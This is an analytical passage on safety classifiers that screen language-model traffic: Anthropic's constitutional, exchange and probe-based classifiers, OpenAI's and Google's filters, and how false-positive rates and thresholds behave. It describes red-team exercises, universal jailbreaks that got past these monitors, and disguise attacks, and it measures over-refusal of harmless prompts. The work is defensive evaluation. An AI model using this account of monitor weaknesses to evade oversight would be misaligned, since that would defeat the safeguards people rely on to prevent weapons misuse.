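Eight milliseconds is less than either version of Prompt Guard 2 took in Datta and Rajasekar's tests, although the model has dozens of times as many parameters. This doesn't show that it needs less compute, because the CTO figure comes from a powerful workstation GPU, and Mayoral-Vilches warns against comparing latencies across his own experiments, let alone other people's. A larger model doesn't guarantee a better head, either. A 30-billion-parameter model from the same company, with its own head, had an AUC of only 0.756 on the same requests.

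The scores were also hard to use on a different kind of attack, prompt injection. Mayoral-Vilches tried the head on 165 injections and 70 harmless texts, with the threshold fixed at 0.5 in advance. The AUC was 0.998, so the head ranked nearly every injection above nearly every harmless text. But it caught only 21 of the injections, because the rest scored below 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught 88 without flagging any harmless texts, though he found that out only after the test. An operator who adopts such a head would have to label a sample of the service's own traffic and use it to set the threshold.

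The CTO check uses a four-billion-parameter model, which must process every prompt even if the main model is a different one. A probe needs no second model because it reads the main model's activations. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that scores both the user's intent and the safety of the response during decoding, and reports an added serving overhead of less than 0.5%.

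## Constitutional Classifiers: from judging the prompt to judging the exchange

A screen that receives only the prompt has to predict how the main model will respond. Anthropic has published two generations of a defence that relies less and less on this prediction. The first, from 2025, had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The second, from January 2026, takes most of its evidence from the main model's computation while the model answers. It needs far less computing power and is probably harder to bypass, but in its final form it can't stop a request before the model starts.

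Both generations target one kind of misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and draw out detailed answers. The field was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They reason that a novice attempting a long technical process needs correct help at nearly every step and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to the novice. Stopping universal jailbreaks is therefore easier than catching every jailbreak attempt, and a screen that stops them may still miss other attempts.

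### Written rules and synthetic examples

The name comes from the "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. In the version for chemical weapons, the permitted categories include high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals. Without them, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as harmful.

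The team used language models to turn these rules into training data. A model without safety training wrote and answered questions in each category, and another model removed any accidental refusals. The team created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreaking techniques. It also used a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To reduce false alarms, it added a large pool of harmless prompts and replies from outside contractors.

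This method avoids the repetitive attack templates found in many public collections. It also lets the company forbid something new by editing the rules and generating fresh examples. But the labels come from the rules and from the models that interpret them, so the classifier will learn any mistake in either.

### The 2025 system

The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model. It receives the whole prompt inside a template that describes the task, and the next token it predicts is the verdict. The team trained it to block harmful requests. Because the output classifier received only the reply, they also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to make the reply unintelligible to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

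The output classifier is a second fine-tuned language model with a small scoring head. After each token of the reply, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the service stops the reply. This method, called streaming classification, lets users read a reply as the model generates it, but the service can't take back what they have already read.

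A stopped reply also can't resume, so what matters is the highest score so far, and one brief spike is enough to cut off a good answer. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If σ(z_t) is the score at token t, they trained on

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × max over s ≤ t of σ(z_s)

and raised ω steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, every token's score contributes to learning, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counts, as it does in use.

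The published results come from two versions of this system. People attacked the first, a prototype with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to break a defence to expose its weaknesses, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have released it.

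The second version was practical to run, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. It used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, the success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. The classifiers increased computation by an estimated 23.7%. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. When the team applied the improved method to the full CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on live traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38-point increase.

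In one comparison, the input classifier provided most of the protection. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against several set-ups. The safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them, a low figure because many testers had reworded the questions until they meant something else. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier may protect less once attackers look for ways around it.

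### The exchange classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They quote the earlier system's computational overhead as 23% and its refusal rate on production traffic as 0.38%, though the second figure was originally an increase in refusals. Their further testing showed that classifying the prompt alone was insufficient, because a harmful request can look harmless until the model's reply makes its meaning clear. The output classifier had the opposite problem, since some replies look harmless without the prompt.

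This kind of disguise makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Neither attack would be much use to a novice who can't check the answers. But Cunningham and colleagues worry that the gap between the two suggests someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

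Their first change was to replace the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the main model generates its reply, the exchange classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. It keeps its intermediate results, so it doesn't reprocess the conversation for each batch. If the score exceeds the threshold at any point, the service stops the reply.

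The team ran its standard input classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, on the whole exchange without training it specially for the task. This took about 50% more compute, mainly because a Haiku-sized model now processed every reply instead of a smaller one.

Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the older pair of classifiers and one against the exchange classifier. They reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four, and 100 hours to find the one against the exchange classifier.

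### The two-stage cascade

The second change, a cascade, reduced the computation required. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation, but the user still gets the answer if the second stage clears the exchange. The team could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own collection. The low threshold was necessary because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

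If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the two classifiers on an exchange, and e is the share of exchanges passed up, then the average cost is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, a new classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and sent it about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages used an average of about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that total, so cutting its compute by a given percentage would save much more than the same percentage cut to the second.

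The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of that reduction. Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute by a factor of three, through a newer model and a more efficient pipeline. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

### Linear probes

Their third change was to replace the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces activations, a list of numbers that the next layer uses. A probe takes these numbers, which the model has to compute anyway, and calculates a score from them:

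p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the vector of activations at token t, concatenated across all layers, W is the learned weights, b is an offset and σ is the sigmoid function. The result is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. An encoder's final layer does the same calculation, but the encoder first has to do its own processing of the text.

This calculation takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

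A raw probe is jumpy, because one odd token can push its score very high. The team therefore averaged the logits, the scores before the sigmoid, over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) × (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1})

They used a window of M = 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. On its own, the token with a logit of 8 would give a probability above 0.999 and end the reply. The average logit is about −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.20, so the reply continues. Smoothing also delays the response to real harm. If the logits change from −2 to 2 and stay there, the average takes nine tokens to rise above zero. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

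Training a probe to score every token raises another difficulty, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. An ordinary loss would teach the probe to give the shared lesson a probability of 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. The team instead gave each position its own weight in the loss:

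L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

BCE is the same binary cross-entropy as in encoder training, with y = 1 for a harmful exchange. The weights add up to 1, and the positions the probe scores as most harmful get the largest weights. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, while a very large τ weights all positions almost equally. The team set τ to 1.

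Suppose an exchange has smoothed logits of −3, −1 and 2 at three positions. Their weights are about 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.20, against 1.50 for a plain average, so the probe is barely penalized for calling the opening harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 2.03, against 0.83 for a plain average. The weighting penalizes the one confident false alarm much more heavily, which is appropriate because that alarm alone would have cut off the user's answer.

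Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, using only red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public set of real chats. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small first-stage classifier and almost as few as the one built from Haiku 4.5. It did worse without the smoothing, without the weighted loss, or with fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so its low miss rate is partly due to flagging scientific content more often.

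A weighted average of the logits from the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier gave the best results. The two made different mistakes more often than a pair of separate classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's. The team chose the weights using the test data, which normally inflates results, but equal weights did almost as well.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a plain-language account of the work, adds that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. That is plausible, but the 7,000 exchanges can't show whether it's true, because the people who wrote those attacks were trying to get past other classifiers. A fair test needs attackers who know about the probe and adapt to it.

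### The four systems compared

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generates its reply. When the score exceeds a threshold, the service also runs the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 1 and the classifier's is −3, the result is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31, so the classifier's score has largely outweighed the probe's. Anthropic tested the system in a month-long shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges would get a second check and 50 would end in a refusal.

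Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The number of vulnerabilities behind each rate is included here because these numbers are small, which the rates alone don't show.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production refusal rate |
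|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most convincing result, and it agrees with the compute formula. Per exchange, the cascade used about 0.43 of the compute of a full second-stage check, while the production system uses about 0.055 because its probe needs very little compute. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, close to the measured improvement of about eightfold. The compute figures, including the 3.5, are relative to the older classifiers, not the main model. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% on traffic for Claude Opus 4, a large model. With a smaller main model, the same second-stage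 classifier would add a larger percentage.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic calls the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different constitutions, main models and samples. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. The production system refused slightly more than either of its two immediate predecessors. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any real attacks.

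The vulnerability rates are the weakest evidence in the table. If the exchange classifier were no harder to break than the older pair, it would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found across both about a quarter of the time by chance. The production system's advantage over the cascade is even weaker evidence, since chance would produce it about half the time. The evidence is stronger when the three systems that judge exchanges are pooled. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and chance would produce a gap that large in their favour less than 5% of the time. Judging the exchange probably helps, but we can't tell from the table which of the three systems is the hardest to break.

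### What the red-teaming covered

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. That is nearly two attempts a minute, so some participants presumably used scripts. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and nobody found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

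The conditions changed between tests. The older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Opus 4, and the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped attackers. Anthropic also cut the rewards for strategies that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

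Anthropic ran the programme, chose the questions and used language models to mark the answers against lists of expected details. In the 2025 exercise, some of the highest-scoring answers did well largely because they were long, and Sharma and colleagues thought many of them were less useful than their scores implied. This kind of marking can therefore overstate an attacker's success as well as miss it. All the questions concerned CBRN weapons, so the results provide no evidence about prompt injection and only weak evidence about harmful requests in other fields, where the line between permitted and forbidden may be harder to draw.

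Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme had more success than its participants. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that these outsiders found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the cascade production-grade and reports that no attack drew answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an undefended model's. That may be accurate for the bounty programme, but someone who read only the abstract would think the cascade was stronger than it was. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the testing organisation FAR.AI also describes finding attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and helping to fix them.

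Anthropic now says that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since reported a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In June 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its newer Claude Mythos model. The company called the jailbreak that had prompted a response from the US government potentially "narrow" and "non-universal". Both claims can be true under Anthropic's definition, because a strategy that works on only a few questions isn't universal, no matter how much harm the answers might do.

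### Why a probe can't act first

A probe reads the main model's activations, which don't exist until the model has started processing the prompt. It therefore can't prevent prefill or keep an attacker's text away from the model. Anthropic's probe monitors exchanges during generation, so at best it saves the compute needed to generate the rest of the reply.

The exchange classifier can still screen a prompt before the main model starts, because it first scores the prompt alone. In the production system, nothing checks the prompt before the main model starts, because the separate classifier runs only when the probe triggers it. Anthropic accepted this because the design greatly reduced the compute needed for screening. Whether the prefill wasted on blocked prompts matters much next to that saving depends on how much accelerator time it takes up.

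Probes are also available to fewer operators. A company that runs its own copy of an open model can read the activations, but one that rents a model through an API normally receives only text. Each main model also needs its own probe, because weights trained on Sonnet 4's activations would not work on Sonnet 4.5's. A separate classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 doesn't need access to activations or retraining for each main model, so it remains the more practical choice for many services.

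### OpenAI's two-tier filter

*ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on a system that browses the web and operates software for its user, also describes a cascade, but its first stage is a fast classifier that decides only whether text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the text falls into a forbidden category, such as help with making a biological weapon. The cascade scans users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the agent's final output, so in principle it can stop a prompt before the main model answers.

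Cunningham and colleagues point out that their first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, whereas OpenAI's looks for a topic. An ordinary biology homework question will probably trigger OpenAI's second check every time, while Anthropic's probe should rarely flag it. But an attacker who wants to avoid OpenAI's second check has to hide the subject as well as the intent, which may be harder to do while still getting a useful answer.

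OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related text. On data resembling live traffic, its recall was 96.0% and its precision 73.7%, so about a quarter of the text it passed to the reasoning model had nothing to do with biology, which is tolerable at a first stage. The reasoning model was tested on deliberately difficult cases, including attacks an earlier version had missed, and had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. Multiplying the two recalls, which gives about 80%, would not fairly estimate the whole filter's recall, because the tests used different material and measured detection of different things.

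Expert attackers at UK AISI also got through OpenAI's defences, finding seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. They had help from information that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including the reasoning monitor's chain of thought. OpenAI patched all seven before sharing the updated system for more tests. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the monitor moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may do better than OpenAI's figures imply.

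OpenAI kept its existing biological safeguards for some time. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, that model used the safeguards described for GPT-5, whose first tier was the same biology classifier. With its next major change, OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's approach. *GPT-5.6* describes new activation classifiers for sensitive fields on two versions of the model, Sol and Terra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it added these classifiers to detect misuse in computer security, and credits them with part of a significant improvement in robustness.

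OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's computer security safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This figure covers all the safeguards together. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate work, so OpenAI lets users in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

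## How often harmless prompts are blocked

Most services receive far more harmless prompts than attacks. Even if a screen wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless ones, its false alarms can outnumber the attacks it catches. The probability that a flagged prompt is an attack therefore depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the screen's recall and false-positive rate.

### From error rates to precision

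Bayes' rule combines the three. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here πR is the share of all traffic that is flagged attacks, and (1 − π)F is the share that is flagged harmless prompts.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. It screens them with the CTO head, the small classifier that Mayoral-Vilches tested, at the threshold that caught 88.9% of harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. The head would flag 889 attacks and about 66,900 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Its precision would be 889 / 67,800, or about 1.3%, so a reviewer would read about 75 harmless prompts for every attack.

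Improving recall would barely raise precision, which would still be only about 1.5% if the head caught every attack. If recall stayed at 88.9% and the false-positive rate fell to 0.05%, the head would flag about 500 harmless prompts and precision would rise to about 64%.

The same rule written as odds shows why the false-positive rate matters so much:

odds that a flagged prompt is an attack = π/(1 − π) × R/F

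Before screening, the odds that a prompt is malicious are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by R/F, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. With a recall of about 90%, R/F is about 13 when F is 6.7% and about 1,800 when F is 0.05%. Most flags are correct only if R/F exceeds 999, which requires a false-positive rate below about 0.09%.

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and few operators know their own. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against impersonation and fraud, recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. For the two false-positive rates above, with recall still at 88.9%, that gives:

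| Base rate | Precision at F = 6.7% | Precision at F = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11.8% | 94.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 64.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.1% |

The figure of 66,900 false alarms is probably much too high for ordinary traffic. The 6.7% rate comes from 14 errors on 210 harmless prompts, all written to look like jailbreak attempts. Ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or polite emails, are easier to classify. Even for prompts like those in the test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11% because the sample is so small.

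A test of that size also couldn't confirm a very low rate. To be 95% confident that a screen's false-positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Those prompts would have to come from the kind of traffic the service receives.

At a false-positive rate of 6.7%, an average user who sends 20 harmless prompts a day gets more than one false alarm a day. At a rate of 0.05%, they get one every hundred days. But someone who works in computer security may trigger the screen every morning, while most other users never do.

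### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

The flag rate also counts the attacks that the screen correctly flags:

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

The flag rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal when most flags are wrong, as in the first example above, where they are 6.8% and 6.7%. They can differ a great deal when most flags are right. In the second example, the screen flags 0.14% of traffic, nearly three times its false-positive rate of 0.05%.

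If attacks are rare, the flag rate is effectively an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but it doesn't measure precision. A service that flags 500 prompts in a million may have caught 500 attackers or refused 500 honest users. So the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers refused can't be used as F in Bayes' rule. A rise in the flag rate can likewise come from more attacks or from a new group of harmless users whose prompts look suspicious.

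An operator can separate the two by labelling a random sample of the flagged prompts. That gives an estimate of precision, and the false-positive rate follows:

F = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − π)

If the flag rate is 0.14% and precision is 64%, the share of harmless prompts that are flagged, F, is 0.05%. The operator needs only a rough estimate of π, the share of all prompts that are attacks, because 1 − π is close to 1 when attacks are rare.

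Recall is much harder to estimate from live traffic. At the CTO head's 6.7% false-positive rate, the 111 attacks it missed would be among about 932,000 unflagged prompts. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those prompts at random would probably find no attacks.

### Setting the threshold

An operator can set the threshold by deciding what share of ordinary conversations the screen may flag, then scoring a large sample of them and picking the value that only that share exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues chose 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In a sample of 100,000, that puts the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. With only 1,000 conversations, the threshold would depend on a single score.

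This method needs no labels, and it allows a fair comparison between classifiers, since each flags the same share of chats and the tester can see which catches more attacks. The method fixes the flag rate, which includes correct flags as well as false positives. But very few ordinary chats are attempts to get help with biological or chemical weapons, so the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers on WildChat was probably only slightly lower than their flag rate.

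A threshold calibrated on one set of conversations can flag a different share of another set. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but two of the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic.

Mayoral-Vilches's results show how many false alarms a small gain in recall can add. He tested the CTO head at two thresholds, the same model generating a verdict in words, and a combination in which the model generated a verdict only for prompts the head scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The last three columns apply his error rates to the million prompts that include 1,000 attacks.

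| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 889 | 66,900 | 1.3% |
| Head, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | 955 | 161,800 | 0.6% |
| Generated verdict | 96.6% | 14.3% | 966 | 142,700 | 0.7% |
| Combination | 94.4% | 14.8% | 944 | 147,900 | 0.6% |

Lowering the head's threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 catches 66 more attacks and flags about 95,000 more harmless prompts, or roughly 1,400 for each extra attack caught. That might be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, but it is hard to justify if a flag means a refusal.

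The combination wrongly flagged more harmless prompts and missed more harmful ones than the generated verdict did, although it took less computation because it generated a verdict for only about a third of the prompts. Many of its false alarms probably came from its design. It generated verdicts only for prompts scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 and applied a threshold of 0.2 to the rest, so it flagged every prompt scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 without generating a verdict. The results at the two thresholds imply that 20 of the 210 harmless prompts scored in that range, which would account for 20 of the combination's 31 false alarms.

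Some classifiers catch few attacks when their false-positive rate is kept tolerable. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections at its default threshold and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. Raising the threshold to lower the false-positive rate to 1% reduced the share of injections caught to 12.8%. Meta had reported catching 71% at that false-positive rate on its own data.

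An operator cannot safely keep the old threshold after retraining a classifier. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same encoder on the same data five times, changing only the random starting point. The five classifiers performed about equally well when each used the threshold that gave it the best F1, but those thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

Customers of Google's Model Armor choose one of three confidence levels instead of a number. The names are easy to misread, because "High" flags the least. Google Cloud describes the levels as follows:

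| Level | What it flags | Risk of false positives | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near-certain violations only | Very low | Live services that put uninterrupted conversations first |
| Medium and above | Content with a medium or high likelihood of violation | Moderate | Standard business applications |
| Low and above | Anything with even a slight sign of a violation | High | With caution, perhaps for jailbreaks and injections where a miss would be very costly |

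For a new deployment, Google Cloud suggests Medium for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and High for hate speech and harassment. For applications such as Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, it recommends High for jailbreaks and injection as well. It advises against Low for general content filters. Once the levels are set, it advises customers to test them on prompts known to be safe, measure false positives on typical traffic and give users a way to report wrongful blocks. If a filter seems too weak, Google Cloud recommends lowering the level for that category alone.

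This is good advice, but customers have to take the measurement because the descriptions don't include error rates. "Very low" could mean a false positive rate of 0.01% or 1%. Precision would be about 90% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher one, given a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a recall of 88.9%.

### False alarms on commercial platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems and advertises them in the article, so it has an interest in finding the built-in filters inadequate.

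The researchers used the same language model on all three platforms and turned on every relevant safety filter at its strictest setting. They took 1,000 harmless prompts from collections of photography prompts, short encyclopedia-style questions, mathematics problems and Python code, and included some with alarming words in innocent contexts, such as a question about the term "kill switch". They also chose 123 jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark that human judges had rated as successful. The last column below applies the results to traffic in which 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

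| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | Jailbreak prompts blocked by the input filter | Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1,000 | 65 of 123 | 35% |
| 2 | 6 of 1,000 | 112 of 123 | 13% |
| 3 | 131 of 1,000 | 114 of 123 | 0.7% |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2, but it also blocked 125 more harmless ones. The precision figures for Platforms 1 and 2 are very rough. Platform 1 had only one false alarm in 1,000 prompts, so its true false-alarm rate could easily be five times higher.

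All seven harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked were requests to review code. Unit 42 suggests that certain keywords or the format of code may resemble an exploit. Platform 3 also blocked 25 code reviews, but 95 of its 131 false alarms were mathematics questions. The only explanation Unit 42 offers for these is the strict setting. Platform 3's 13.1% false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. With the same filter, a homework service might have a much higher rate and a travel agency a much lower one.

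With the input filters turned off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts. Most of the attacks that the filters blocked would therefore probably have failed anyway, while every harmless prompt they blocked left a user without an answer.

The comparison is also dated and hard to check. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, and the platforms may have changed their filters since. Some of its counts conflict. The text gives 51 missed jailbreak prompts for Platform 1, but the number blocked implies 58.

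### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Over-refusal tests measure false alarms on harmless prompts chosen because they resemble forbidden ones. XSTest uses prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a test at school. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its own guard model wrongly flagged 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

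NotInject does the same with words that often appear in prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false alarms by the number of these trigger words in a prompt. IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%. Because NotInject contains only harmless prompts, a screen that never flags anything would get a perfect score. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, but it also missed almost every attack in the PromptScreen test.

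Shire and Kim tested classifiers on 872 harmless prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, selected for topics such as security and system prompts, and on another 600 harmless prompts written to resemble injections. Their best classifier, a DeBERTa encoder, had an F1 of 0.988 on an ordinary test and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in it, but it flagged 31% of the collected prompts and 48% of those written to resemble injections.

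They also ran several existing screens at their default settings. The recall figures here come from the ordinary test, and the false-positive rates come from all 1,472 difficult harmless prompts.

| Screen | Recall | False-positive rate on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |

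Prompt Guard 2 had the fewest false alarms but missed nearly two-thirds of the attacks. ProtectAI looks like the best compromise of the four for this kind of traffic, though a false alarm rate of one in five would still frustrate a security team.

Some triggers are easy to identify. The DeBERTa encoder flagged 59% of the collected prompts that contained explicit instructions, such as asking the model to play a role, and 25% of the others. A simpler classifier based on word counts gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to hijack the model's role. It also flagged a quarter of harmless legal texts but no medical ones, perhaps because legal writing is full of commands and prohibitions.

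A list of keywords and patterns did worst. It caught only 3.5% of attacks on the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts, which discuss attacks without attempting them.

Raising the threshold would not unblock most of these prompts. In one training run, the DeBERTa encoder was confidently wrong about 32% of the difficult prompts, giving them a score of at least 0.9. When Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-positive rate on the collected prompts was 23%.

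Shire and Kim then retrained the encoder with 419 hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble attacks) added. The false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected prompts. The encoder seems to have learned to recognise one style of harmless prompt rather than harmless prompts in general. Hard negatives taken from real conversations might work better, but they didn't test that. Until someone does, a low false-positive rate on a developer's own hard negatives, such as JavelinGuard's 1.9% on JavelinBench, is weak evidence of a low rate on other people's.

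Shire and Kim warn that these are stress tests and do not predict false-positive rates on live traffic. An airline's chat window would receive few such prompts. A coding assistant that security researchers use might receive them all day, so the 31% is much more relevant to its operator.

### What a balanced benchmark leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so it depends on the proportion of attacks in the test. On a benchmark that is half attacks, the CTO head at a threshold of 0.3 would be about 91% accurate. On the million prompts with 1,000 attacks, it would be 93% accurate even though nearly 99% of its flags were wrong. A screen that let everything through would be 50% accurate on the benchmark and 99.9% accurate on the million prompts.

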